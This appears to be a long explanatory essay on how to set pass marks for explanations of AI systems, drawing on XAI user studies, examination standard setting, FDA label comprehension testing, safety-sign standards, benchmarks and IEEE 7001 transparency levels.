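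A follow-up, *Loss in Value* by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, had more encouraging results. It compared two versions of an AI's explanations in a study of 69 people, who each made 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the versions on one prediction, and loss in value showed differences on six. Loss in value also revealed that women made significantly smaller errors than men with both versions, which right-or-wrong scoring did not show.

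A noisier measure might find more differences too, so finding more does not show that a measure is more accurate. The researchers also picked out the six cases by looking at charts. Their best evidence is that they could explain these cases. The newer version listed the AI's top five options for its previous move. In three of the six cases, the game had barely changed, so the old list was still a good guide. In the other three, the latest move had made the list obsolete, but people who had seen it relied on it anyway. A designer could act on that finding, which counting correct answers would not have revealed.

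Evidence can therefore show that one scoring rule detects something real that another misses. That doesn't make loss in value the right measure for every purpose. The rule counts a wrong prediction as serious only if the AI rated the predicted move much lower than the move it chose. Nobody has to set a policy to obtain those ratings, but they may be wrong, and users most need a good mental model when they are. Suppose a self-driving car's software rates two routes as almost equal because its data don't include the ice on one of them. The rule barely penalises a user who predicts the wrong route, even though the icy route could end in a crash.

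Koujalgi and colleagues also leave researchers to decide which wrong answers are close to the right one. In basketball, a two-point jump shot looks like a three-point jump shot but is worth the same as a dunk. A defender trying to block a shot needs to predict what it will look like, while someone forecasting the score needs to predict only how many points it is worth.

*Measures for explainable AI* raises the question of whether people need an AI at all if they can predict what it will do, so even a perfect prediction score may not be ideal.

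### Understanding without performance, and the reverse

Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method to study mental models, citing two older findings. St-Cyr and Burns found that people who drew more adequate diagrams did not do better at a prediction task. Berry and Broadbent found that people could run a simulated industrial process well even when their understanding of it was limited or incorrect. Operators like these might do well under normal conditions but struggle when something unusual happens.

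The 2018 paper nonetheless allows one measure to replace another in some circumstances. Researchers could examine the mental models of 10 to 12 people, and if people with better models also performed better, later studies could measure performance alone. This is reasonable in principle, because whether two measures correlate is an empirical question, but 12 people are too few to answer it. If the correlation were 0.6 among 12 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04, which is almost no relationship, to 0.87. Researchers would also have to decide how strong a correlation would justify dropping one of the measures.

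### Placebo explanations

The clearest evidence that measures can give conflicting results comes from experiments with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful new information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught people two chess tactics through practice puzzles in which an AI recommended moves. A real explanation might be "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The placebo for the same puzzle was "This move is the most advantageous", which people already knew because the AI had recommended it. A third group got recommendations without explanations.

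Everyone then solved test puzzles without help. The researchers scored each puzzle as 1 divided by the square root of the product of moves and seconds. Somebody who solves a puzzle in 2 moves and 50 seconds scores 0.1, as does somebody who takes 4 moves and 25 seconds. The formula thus fixes how much speed makes up for mistakes, and a chess teacher might well dispute that trade-off.

The researchers excluded unfinished, very slow and very error-prone attempts, which left 70 people in the test data. Those who had received real explanations averaged 0.129, those with placebos 0.102 and those with none 0.110. Only the difference between real explanations and placebos was significant. During practice, when the AI was still helping, the placebo group had done significantly better than the group without explanations, so a researcher who looked only at the practice results might have concluded that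 the placebos worked.

The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the AI or the power of its explanations. Even people who received no explanations were about as satisfied as the rest, perhaps because the others were annoyed that the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared.

The chess experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in ratings. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, addressed this with a larger experiment and a test for equivalence. They divided 189 people equally into the same three kinds of group and asked them to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start drawing a state pension. Real explanations gave reasons, for example that a person with a long lifespan should start later to get higher monthly payments. Placebos only restated that the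 correct age would produce the most benefits.

After ten practice scenarios, people completed ten more without help. Those who had received real explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had received placebo explanations and 2.87 years for those who had received none.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Error on the test | Significantly smaller with real explanations (P = 0.0025) |
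| Satisfaction with the AI | Equivalent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with the practice | Neither a significant difference nor equivalence |
| Perceived explanatory power | Neither a significant difference nor equivalence |

The paper's summary that users found the two kinds of explanation "equally satisfying" is therefore true of only one of the three ratings. That result also depends on the researchers' decision to treat ratings within half a point as equivalent. Their figures imply that the ratings would not quite have counted as equivalent under a limit of 0.45 points.

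The one equivalent rating also had the least to do with understanding, since two of the three statements behind it were about enjoying the AI or the collaboration. The statements about explanatory power, for example that the explanations helped people understand the scenarios, are closer to what Hoffman's group means by explanation satisfaction. People who agreed more strongly with those statements did make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). This correlation is hard to interpret because people saw their errors and bonus payments before giving their ratings, and some may have inferred from a good result that the explanations had helped.

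These experiments show that a good explanation and an empty one can get equivalent ratings on one plausible measure of satisfaction while differing on a test. A pensions agency that required an average error below 2.75 years would approve the real explanations and reject the placebos, but if it instead required a minimum level of satisfaction with the AI, it would probably approve both or reject both. The experiments don't show that ratings are worthless, or that the scale Hoffman's group designed would fail to detect a placebo.

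A pass on one measure therefore cannot substitute for a pass on another without evidence that the two are correlated for those users and tasks. Someone also has to decide which measure matters. An agency that wants people to choose their retirement age well should test their choices, but the ratings might be enough for a company that only wants customers to enjoy its chess program.

### Validating the satisfaction scale

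Hoffman's group tested its satisfaction scale before recommending it, and had to judge whether the results were good enough. The draft scale had nine statements, such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail." At a DARPA meeting, 35 people working on XAI rated each statement as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction.

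The researchers summarised these judgements with the content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975. Scribbr's *What Is Content Validity?* gives the standard formula:

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

Here *N* is the number of raters and *n* is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is +1 if everyone calls it essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. *Calculating CVR* (Genareo, 2023) also describes the ratio as a direct transformation of the number of raters who agree that an item is essential.

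Hoffman and colleagues say they counted raters who chose either "essential" or "useful", which can reverse the sign of the result. If 10 of 35 raters call a statement essential, 15 call it useful and 10 call it unnecessary, Lawshe's formula gives (10 − 17.5) / 17.5, or −0.43. Counting the "useful" votes as well gives (25 − 17.5) / 17.5, or +0.43. Raters who picked one of the three answers at random would average about +0.33 under this count and −0.33 under Lawshe's.

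The average ratios in the paper were 0.43 for both people with doctorates and those who called themselves researchers, 0.57 for others and 0.60 for computer scientists. The paper cites a critical value of 0.50, so the first two groups fell short. Hoffman and colleagues still took the results to show "reasonably high agreement", given their "relatively large sample size".

The sample size is a better defence than it may seem, because a critical value is meant to rule out agreement by coincidence, which is less likely in a large panel. If each of 35 raters had a 50 percent chance of calling an item essential, 23 or more would do so less than 5 percent of the time. The critical value for a panel of this size is therefore about 0.31, and 0.43 is well above it. However, the published averages are for subgroups, and smaller panels need higher ratios. The calculation also assumes Lawshe's way of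 counting. With the broader count, raters answering at random would typically exceed 0.31 too.

People using a statistical cut-off still had to choose which votes to count, which critical value to adopt and what to do when some averages fell below it. It was also unclear where the usual critical values came from. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, observed that researchers used the ratio widely although nobody had reported how to calculate the original values.

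In a second check, eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane prediction and navigation by phone. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference, but with so few people it missed the 5 percent level. The paper calls a P value below 0.08 "marginally significant". The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. They are probably easier to detect than a placebo, which can be fluent, relevant and true.

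The 2018 paper concludes that the scale "is valid", but *Measures for explainable AI* describes the group's own evaluations as small-scale and says that further research on validity would be valuable. It recommends a version of the scale with seven statements.

### Scientific norms and policy

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that it has anything to do with policy. On this view, the 5 percent level and the critical values for content validity are scientific norms, which researchers apply in the same way whatever their sponsors or politics. Someone who objects to the 2018 validation is therefore pointing out a statistical mistake and need not mention goals or costs.

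The critic is right about some of the decisions. Comparing a count of "essential" and "useful" votes with a critical value designed for "essential" votes alone is a mistake, whatever the scale is for. Nearly all researchers also share these norms' aim of not mistaking chance for a finding. It seems better to admit that some thresholds come from a discipline's norms, even though people had to adopt them, because calling every such convention a policy would make the claim about metrics true by definition.

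But these norms concern whether there is enough evidence to believe a claim. The pension experiment is good evidence that real explanations taught people more than placebos did, but no statistical convention determines whether an average error of two and a half years is good enough for someone about to retire.

How much evidence to demand can also depend on how people will use the result, as Rudner argued about drugs and belt buckles. A laboratory that wants a quick questionnaire for comparing prototypes might reasonably accept a scale supported by a P value just under 0.08. If a regulator planned to require a minimum satisfaction score before diagnostic software could be sold, it should want much stronger evidence that patients and doctors would not give an empty explanation the same score.

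## Pass marks for understanding in testing, medicine and safety signs

Examiners, drug regulators and designers of warning signs have long had to decide how much understanding is enough. Examiners have the most developed methods. They call the work standard setting, and it produces a cut score, the score that separates passing from failing. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996), a training module for test developers, mentions a catalogue from the 1980s that listed 38 methods. Many early standard setters assumed that a correct cut score existed and that their job was to find it. If they were right, researchers might also be able to discover thresholds for explanations of AI, and Hoffman and his co-authors would be wrong about where metrics come from.

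### The Angoff method

William Angoff, an American testing specialist, described the best-known method in 1971, partly in a footnote. His main text proposed deciding whether a barely acceptable candidate would get each question right or wrong. The footnote suggested estimating a probability instead, and that is the version examiners adopted. It works as follows:

1. The examiners recruit panellists who know the subject and the people who take the test.
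2. The panellists agree on a picture of a minimally competent person, who knows just enough to pass.
3. For each question, each panellist estimates the probability that this person would answer correctly.
4. The examiners add up each panellist's estimates, which gives the score that the panellist expects from this person.
5. They average these sums to get the cut score.

In an invented example, a hospital wants to know which nurses can work unsupervised with an AI system that looks for fractures in X-rays. Nurses see five X-rays and predict whether the system will report a fracture in each one. Three panellists picture a nurse who is only just ready to work unsupervised and make these estimates.

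| X-ray | Panellist 1 | Panellist 2 | Panellist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fracture | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No fracture | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Hairline fracture | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Image blurred by movement | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Metal implant near the bone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The average of the three sums is 3.5 out of 5, or 70 percent. Since nobody can score 3.5, the hospital has to round. Cizek advises rounding up, which would make the pass mark four out of five, or 80 percent. A test with 50 X-rays would avoid most of this distortion.

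In this procedure, the panellists mostly estimate facts that could be checked by observation, such as how often a certain kind of nurse would be right about blurred images. They set the standard earlier, when they decide what kind of nurse to picture. If the hospital told them that a radiologist would check every result, they might reasonably picture a less knowledgeable nurse, and all fifteen estimates would fall.

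### How far the cut score moves

Cizek gives the ratings of 13 judges who twice estimated, for each of ten questions, how many of 100 minimally competent people would answer correctly. Panels often work in rounds so that members can compare their ratings with others' and reconsider. The judges' averages ranged from 57 to 82 percent in the first round and from 63 to 79 percent in the second. The overall average rose only slightly, from 72.6 to 73.8 percent, giving a pass mark of eight questions out of ten.

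The judges still disagreed widely about some questions. For the one they considered hardest, one judge's final estimate was 40 people in 100 and another's was 90. If the panel had included only the five most lenient judges, the average would have been 69 percent and seven correct answers would have been enough to pass. A larger panel makes the result more stable. But when judges' ratings move closer together after they see one another's, the reason may only be that people dislike being the odd one out.

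The method used to set a pass mark can matter more than the choice of judges. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) describes an experiment in which the same eight judges set a pass mark for the same professional examination using two methods. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a barely passing candidate should be able to reject, and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. In Ebel's method, they group questions by difficulty and relevance and estimate how many in each group the candidate would get right. Nedelsky's method gave a pass mark of 46 percent, and Ebel's gave 69 percent.

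Glass estimated that 63 percent of candidates would pass under the lower mark and 7 percent under the higher. These figures are less certain than the pass marks, because he assumed that candidates would average half marks. If they had averaged 80 percent with the same spread of scores, about 81 percent would have passed under the higher mark and nearly everyone under the lower. The choice of method would still have decided whether nearly a fifth of candidates passed.

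Some of the gap probably comes from a flaw in Nedelsky's method. A candidate who can reject every wrong answer has a probability of 1 of being right, and one left with two options has a probability of 0.5, so a judge who thinks the true figure is 0.8 can't record it. According to Cizek, judges are reluctant to record a certainty, so the method tends to produce low pass marks. Evidence can therefore count against a method of setting thresholds, even if it can't show which threshold is correct.

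In 1993 a report for the National Academy of Education called Angoff's method "fundamentally flawed" as a way to set levels on a national survey of American pupils, partly because panellists may be unable to picture a borderline pupil and keep that picture in mind. Cizek noted in 1996 that few people had tested whether they can. The concern is serious for XAI, where panellists would have to imagine a borderline user of a system they may barely know themselves.

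### Glass and his critics

In a 1978 journal article, Glass concluded that every attempt to derive a cut score is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". American states were then introducing minimum-competence tests for school leavers, and his argument started a dispute that testing specialists still cite.

One of his complaints was that people set pass marks without looking at the questions. In one reading test, seven- and eight-year-olds heard a word and had to pick it out from three similar ones. "Firm" and "girl" tested the same narrow skill, but 56 percent of pupils got "firm" right and 88 percent got "girl" right. A pass mark of eight out of ten would therefore be much harder to reach on a test full of words like "firm". A pass mark for predicting an AI's moves would likewise be easier or harder to reach depending on which moves researchers choose.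 Angoff's method partly solves this problem, because panellists who recognise that a question is hard will lower their estimates for it.

Glass's objection to minimal competence itself is harder to answer. Skill varies continuously, and nothing marks the point where competence begins. Glass asked, for example, for the lowest typing speed at which a person can hold a job as a secretary. For any speed above zero, someone slower is probably holding such a job, so whoever sets the standard has to decide how many exceptions to tolerate.

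He also considered whether research could locate such a place. In an experiment by James Block, 91 eighth-graders learned matrix algebra, most of them in groups that kept studying until they reached 65, 75, 85 or 95 percent on a test. Block concluded that the 95 percent level was best for learning and the 85 percent level was best for attitudes toward algebra. Glass doubted that the attitude results showed a peak at 85. Even if they did, a teacher would still have to decide how much enthusiasm to give up for a given gain in learning.

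The statistician John Tukey suggested to Glass a more promising candidate for a natural threshold. Telephone operators never became more than 98 percent accurate, however long they trained, so an employer would be foolish to demand 99 percent. But the employer can't tell from this limit whether 98 percent is good enough, or whether 90 would do.

Glass recommended that, where possible, evaluators give up cut scores and ask whether performance had risen or fallen. He admitted that a similar problem remains, since somebody must still decide how large a decline calls for action. He still preferred this approach because people agree more readily about whether a change is good than about whether a level is good. Most XAI experiments already follow his advice by comparing groups with and without explanations.

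His critics granted that setting a standard takes judgement. According to Shepard's summary of the dispute in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980), James Popham replied that a standard can depend on judgement without being capricious, and most of the field accepted this answer. "Arbitrary" can mean that someone had to decide, or that they decided thoughtlessly. A panel that has read every question, heard the reasons of people who disagree and seen how real candidates perform still has to decide, but it is hardly deciding thoughtlessly.

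Popham, Ronald Hambleton and Michael Scriven also argued that flawed standards may be better than none. If a licensing board has to admit some people and refuse others, it will probably decide better with a valid test and a debatable pass mark than with no test. Shepard found this argument compelling, provided someone shows that the board would be sorting people anyway and that the benefits of the standard exceed the harm to those it misclassifies.

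She did not think careful judgement refuted Glass, because people who score just above and just below a cut score are almost the same, however thoughtfully a panel chose it. She proposed asking what the test is for. A licensing board needs a line between passing and failing, but someone judging a teaching programme can learn more from the whole range of scores. Likewise, a hospital deciding which nurses may work unsupervised needs a cut score, while a laboratory choosing between two explanation methods may need only a ranking.

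Popham defended cut scores as reasoned decisions, while Glass attacked them as unreasoned. Neither thought that a panel discovers the score, which is the point that matters for Hoffman and his co-authors.

### From policy to passing score

The psychometrician Michael Kane later distinguished two meanings of "standard". In a passage that Cizek quotes, he defines the performance standard as "the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose" and the passing score as a point on the test's scale that represents it. For the X-ray system, the performance standard might be that a nurse can tell when the system's result needs a second look, and the passing score might be four correct predictions out of five.

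This allows two checks on a cut score. The first is whether nurses who score four or more can tell when a result needs a second look. Evidence can settle this, for example a comparison of their scores with what supervisors see on the ward, and it might show that a pass mark of four is wrong even though everyone accepts the policy behind it. The second is whether that ability is enough for unsupervised work, which is a decision for whoever is responsible for the patients.

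Testing organisations divide the work along similar lines. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) explain in *Setting Performance Standards* that panels usually recommend a score to a body such as a medical board or a state board of education, which can accept, adjust or reject it. Panels rarely set the standard themselves. Ideally, the body has already approved a written description of each level of performance, which the panel translates into a score. This arrangement closely matches the claim made by Hoffman and his co-authors.

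The translation is open to influence. Panels usually begin with a talk about the purpose of the test. Cizek and colleagues describe how, if the aim is to raise expectations, a person of high status might tell panellists about the low standards of the past and the needs of employers. After such a talk, the same panel would presumably choose a higher pass mark for the same questions.

Some methods of setting a pass mark contain an implicit judgement about how bad each kind of error is. In the contrasting groups method, people who know the candidates sort them into competent and not competent, and the examiners compare the two groups' scores. Livingston and Zieky, who wrote the standard handbook, suggest setting the pass mark at the score where half the candidates with that score are competent. By the formula for costs and thresholds, this implies that passing an incompetent person is as bad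 as failing a competent one. A hospital that considered passing an incompetent person nine times as bad should choose the score at which 90 percent are competent.

Richard Jaeger would recruit a separate panel from each group with a legitimate interest in the test, take the median of each panel's recommended pass marks and adopt the lowest median. If the medians were 75 percent for nurses, 85 for radiologists and 92 for patients, the pass mark would be 75. This protects candidates from an unduly harsh standard, which is a reasonable priority for a school-leaving test. A hospital worried about missed fractures might prefer the highest median.

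*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the testing profession's main rulebook, published by three American associations for education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME). Cizek and colleagues quote the 1999 edition as stating that standard setting embodies "value judgments as well as technical and empirical considerations". According to the course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores*, the 2014 edition requires test developers to document clearly the rationale and procedures behind a cut score. This documentation at least lets people who disagree with a value judgement see where it was made.

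The 1999 edition also sets a policy of its own, that the level required to pass a licensing test should depend on what the occupation demands and should not be adjusted to control how many people pass. The US Army did the opposite when it set its wartime minimum for officers according to how many it needed. Glass believed that supply and demand governed almost all licensing examinations in his day.

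Boards are still tempted to lower a pass mark when too many candidates would fail. Training material from FSBPT, the federation of American licensing boards for physical therapists, describes an imaginary board whose experts arrive at a pass mark of 80 percent. Half the candidates would fail, so the board proposes its traditional 70 percent instead. The expert who comments on the case sees more room for this in voluntary certification than in licensing. A public licence exists mainly to protect people from incompetent practitioners, who are no safer when practitioners are in short supply.

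### Medicine labels and leaflets

People who buy a medicine without a prescription must judge from the label alone whether it is safe for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore sometimes requires companies to test whether consumers understand a proposed label. Its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends questions about invented people, such as whether Sally, who is pregnant, may take the drug. Consumers can look at the label while they answer.

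The company first lists the messages that the label must convey and identifies those with the greatest clinical consequences, such as messages about the dose or a dangerous interaction. Before the study, it sets a target for the share of consumers who must understand each of these messages. Each target should reflect the message's clinical importance. Less critical messages, such as advice to keep to a healthy diet, need no target.

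To succeed, the company must show that comprehension in the wider population is probably above the target. The FDA recommends a 95 percent confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true rate. The lower end of that range has to exceed the target. Suppose the target is 85 percent and 90 percent of participants answer correctly. The lower end is about 87 percent with 400 participants, so the label passes, but about 83 percent with 100 participants, so it fails.

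The FDA thus separates two thresholds that XAI researchers often merge. The level of confidence is the same for a skin cream as for a drug that can cause internal bleeding, but the target varies with what happens to people who misunderstand. The guidance gives no target percentages and no formula for deriving one from a clinical consequence. Companies have to propose their own targets and can ask the FDA to comment on their plans.

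A group can also do badly even when the overall rate is high. The FDA wants studies to include enough people with low literacy to examine their results separately. If they make up a fifth of participants and 60 percent of them understand a warning, compared with 95 percent of everyone else, the overall rate is 88 percent. The label could meet a target of 85 percent even though two in five people with low literacy didn't understand it. The FDA calls for reporting both results, but somebody still has to decide whether the lower one is acceptable.

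People who pass the test may still use the drug unsafely. The FDA states that comprehension data do not predict behaviour, which it evaluates in separate studies of actual use. It also asks researchers to record people's own words, because someone who guesses between "okay" and "not okay" will be right half the time. For example, a consumer who says that Sally shouldn't take the drug "because she might be allergic" gives the right answer without understanding the warning.

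In the European Union, a company must consult patients about a medicine's package leaflet. The European Commission's *Guidance concerning consultations with target patient groups for the package leaflet* (2006) traces this duty to a directive that requires the leaflet to reflect the results of the consultation. *The practical application of readability user tests*, by Diapharm, a consultancy that runs such tests, describes interviews of 30 to 45 minutes with 12 to 15 questions on the leaflet's important points. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* says participants should be able to find the information, answer in their own words and act appropriately in an imagined situation.

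Readers must find information as well as understand it, and some are lost at each step. If 80 percent of readers find the passage on pregnancy and 80 percent of those understand it, only 64 percent have learned what they need. A developer who shows users an explanation and asks what it means tests only whether they understand it. In a clinic, users may never see the explanation if they have to press a button to open it.

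The Norwegian agency points out that a consultation only shows which sections of a leaflet need work and does not itself improve them. Mandatory testing has not made European leaflets easy to read. RAPS reported in *European Commission recommends changes to SmPC* that the Commission found the language often too complex, and that elderly people and those with low literacy are particularly disadvantaged. A test can set a minimum standard for the points it covers without improving the rest of the document.

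### Safety signs

Designers test safety symbols by asking people what the symbols mean. A symbol for a hot surface or a toxic gas has to make sense to people who can't read the words beside it. ANSI, the American standards institute, says its standard for such symbols, Z535.3, is meant for a diverse population with a range of reading skills.

The American standard and its ISO counterpart have set different pass marks for much the same kind of comprehension test. A symbol that scores between the two marks is acceptable under one standard and inadequate under the other, even though the answers are the same. This shows that the pass mark is not determined by the test itself.

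The reasons for the different levels are less clear. One committee may have given more weight to the danger of a misunderstood symbol, or expected more help from accompanying text. The committees may also have disagreed about what a well-designed symbol can achieve, which is a factual question.

How hard a pass mark is to reach depends on the kind of question asked. According to In Compliance Magazine, the 2022 revision of Z535.3 dropped multiple-choice testing as outdated. Suppose 60 percent of people know what a symbol means and everyone else guesses among four options. A multiple-choice test would then record 70 percent correct, while a test that asked people to explain the symbol would record 60. A committee that switched from the first test to the second but kept the same pass mark would raise its standard, even if it didn't intend to.

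A familiar message may need a new test when its picture changes. Z535.3 specifies what the image should show for 40 messages, but the drawings came from many sources and varied in style. When designers set out to redraw them as a consistent family, the IIID's *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* called for formal tests of the new versions' comprehension and legibility.

### What carries over to explanations of AI

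An examination's pass mark applies to people, while a label's target applies to a document, so "80 percent" can mean either that a user must correctly predict 80 percent of cases or that 80 percent of users must correctly predict a given case. Suppose 100 nurses each predict what the X-ray system will do in five cases, and 80 percent of their predictions are right. The table shows two ways this could happen.

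| Result | Nurses who get at least four of five right | Cases that at least 80% of nurses get right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 nurses get everything right and 20 get everything wrong | 80 of 100 | 5 of 5 |
| Every nurse gets the implant wrong and the rest right | 100 of 100 | 4 of 5 |

In the second row, every nurse passes, but none knows how the system behaves when a metal implant is near the bone. If the system misses fractures in those cases, the hospital has certified 100 people who will all make the same dangerous mistake. An Angoff cut score would not prevent this, because correct answers on easy cases can make up for wrong answers on hard ones. The FDA's practice of setting a separate target for each critical message would prevent it, and seems the most useful practice for XAI researchers to borrow.

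Researchers evaluating explainable AI could just as easily set targets in advance. When the ratings of their satisfaction scale partly fell short, Hoffman and his colleagues had to decide afterwards how much that mattered. A researcher who sets a target beforehand can still argue that it was too strict, but readers will know that the argument came after the result. Panels would help too, provided the hospital tells them what the users will be doing and includes someone who speaks for patients.

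Other fields have the advantage of stable content. A drug label stays the same for every customer until the company changes it, so one study can cover millions of purchases. An *OMB approval memo* describes an FDA plan to go further and test a model label for an overdose treatment. Companies would then add the details of their own products. An AI system may produce a new explanation for every case, and users who understood the fifty explanations in a study may not understand the next one. An update to the system can also change the correct answers to a prediction task.

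This is a practical difficulty more than an objection in principle. Examiners regularly write new questions and have panels rate them. A hospital could likewise set pass marks for different kinds of case, such as images with implants, and draw fresh examples after each update. It would have to pay for repeated testing and decide how large a change to the system invalidates the old results.

The correct answers are also less certain when a test asks why an AI system did something. Pharmacologists know whether Sally can take the drug, and anyone can check a prediction against what the AI does. But if a nurse explains why the system missed a fracture, a marker can compare her answer only with the system's own explanation or an expert's account of it, and either may be wrong. If an explanation has low fidelity, a high comprehension score would mean that users had understood a false account of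 the system.

The hardest problem may be that the population of users is undefined. A nursing examiner has met hundreds of people who were barely ready to practise and can picture one. Nobody has that experience with the users of a system released last month, who may range from radiologists to patients reading their own scans. Panellists could watch people use the system for some weeks before estimating anything, or sort real users by how well they coped, as in the contrasting groups method. Until then, a cut score from Angoff's method would be an average of guesses about a borderline user whom no panellist has met.

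## What published evaluations, technical standards and laws say is enough

A hospital that cannot assemble a suitable panel might look for an existing threshold, but very few papers, standards or laws on explaining AI give a number that separates an adequate explanation from an inadequate one. Researchers have published thousands of papers on the subject, standards bodies have graded systems by their transparency, and legislators have required systems to be "sufficiently transparent" and explanations to be "meaningful". The clearest examples of such numbers are in American credit law, where a regulator and a legislature set them.

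### Research papers

Many researchers who propose a new way of explaining AI never test it on people. Nauta and colleagues (2023) reviewed about 300 papers from leading AI conferences held between 2014 and 2020. According to the summary of that review in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), a third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few explanations that looked convincing, and a fifth reported a test with users.

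Suh and colleagues searched much more widely and found far fewer tests. Their database search returned 18,254 papers on XAI, and 253 of them had a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of all the papers returned, reported a study with people.

The true share is probably much higher, because the search terms covered "user test" and "user interview" but not "user study", a very common name for such an experiment. The search would also miss a paper that mentioned its participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their estimate were ten times too low, only 7 percent of papers would include a test with people.

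Their count does not show how many explanations were good enough. They scored a paper 1 if it tested its method on people and 0 if it did not, so a paper could score 1 even if those people understood nothing. Many of the tests were also undemanding. Some researchers only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. Others compared the method's explanations with one that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic.

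Researchers have proposed many measures for evaluating explainable AI. *Unifying VXAI* sorts measures from 362 publications into 41 groups, which it arranges under seven qualities, such as fidelity and parsimony (roughly, brevity). It covers only measures that software can calculate without human participants. Timo Speith, a philosopher at the University of Bayreuth, included measures that involve people and counted nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. He presented this preliminary figure at a 2025 seminar, which Stumpf, Teso and Daly describe in *Explainability in Focus*.

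There are probably far fewer than 250 distinct ideas, since Speith found many synonyms and overlapping terms. He also found that researchers often don't distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding an output or a model. A patient may understand the sentence "Your blood pressure raised your risk score" without knowing what the score means or how the model would treat someone else.

With so many measures available, a company selling an AI system can report whichever ones its explanations do well on. A hospital comparing two suppliers may then find that they reported no measures in common.

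### The case for standard benchmarks

On one view, this disorder is the main problem and the reason thresholds are missing. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that the field lacks reliable, standardised "metrics", by which they mostly mean measures. Researchers can change the settings of existing measures until a favoured method does well, or tune an explanation to a measure without making it any truer to the model. Seth and Sankarapu want separate benchmarks for sectors such as healthcare and finance, and measures that resist such manipulation. They think that without these, it will be hard to ensure that companies comply with the law.

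They are right that a threshold is of little use without a standard procedure. Young's scores for DeepSeek-R1 illustrate that the procedure alone can determine whether a model passes. Shared benchmarks would also create a record of what explanation methods can achieve. A regulator who knew that no method had ever scored above 80 percent, for example, would hesitate to require 95 percent.

Fidelity is hard to benchmark because nobody has the correct explanations to compare against. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. They suggest checking whether different methods produce the same explanation in comparable cases. Agreement is some evidence that an explanation is right, but they warn that all the methods may agree and be wrong, so they also want each method to give consistent explanations across related cases. A benchmark that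 rewarded agreement alone could give high scores to methods that share the same error.

Even perfect measures of fidelity and simplicity would not determine how much of one to give up for the other. The most faithful explanation is a complete description of the model, which nobody could follow. Schuster and Boge cite a proposal by the philosopher Anders Søgaard to minimise a weighted sum of how far the explanation departs from the model and how long it is. In an invented example, the weights would decide between explanation A, which disagrees with the model in 10 percent of cases and lists 20 factors, and explanation B, which disagrees in 25 percent and lists 5.

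A has 15 more factors than B and 15 percentage points less disagreement, so the two are equally good if one more factor is as bad as one more point of disagreement. A developer looking for a fault will mind the extra factors less and should choose A, while a patient may mind them more and prefer B. A benchmark could supply the four numbers in this example, but the weight given to each extra factor depends on who needs the explanation and what for.

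*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tries to standardise evaluation by having a language model rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and trust calibration. The model rates them from the standpoint of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The instructions and settings are fixed, so other researchers can easily repeat the procedure. The model's ratings correlated fairly well with people's (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement about order).

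That correlation measures only how closely the language model and people agree on the order of the explanations. If the model rated every explanation two points higher than people did, the correlation would be unchanged, but a pass mark of 5 would let through explanations that people had rated 3. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues use the model's ratings for comparison and do not offer them as a substitute for human assessment. The ratings suit someone choosing between methods, but anyone who wanted a pass mark would have to set it separately for the language model.

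Seth and Sankarapu want their sector benchmarks to match what users and regulators need. To build one for consumer lending, for example, they would have to find out what a regulator requires of an explanation. Participants in Speith's seminar similarly called for more standardised evaluation, but added that researchers can rarely do well on every criterion at once and must set priorities according to context.

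### Technical standards

IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, published by the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. It defines five groups of people who need transparency: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale of levels. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the levels for end users. The table lists them, with invented examples for a system that looks for fractures in X-rays.

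| Level | What an end user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | The system reports "fracture" and nothing else |
| 1 | General information about how the system works | A leaflet about its training data |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | An online guide that a nurse can explore |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases | Why did it report a fracture here? |
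| 4 | Answers to "what if?" questions | What would it report if the image were sharper? |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Comments that get shorter as the nurse gains experience |

A buyer can use these levels to tell suppliers what to build, and an assessor can use them to grade a finished system. Somebody still has to decide which level a fracture detector needs. If a system reaches level 4 for end users but only level 1 for accident investigators, the buyer also has to decide whether that is acceptable.

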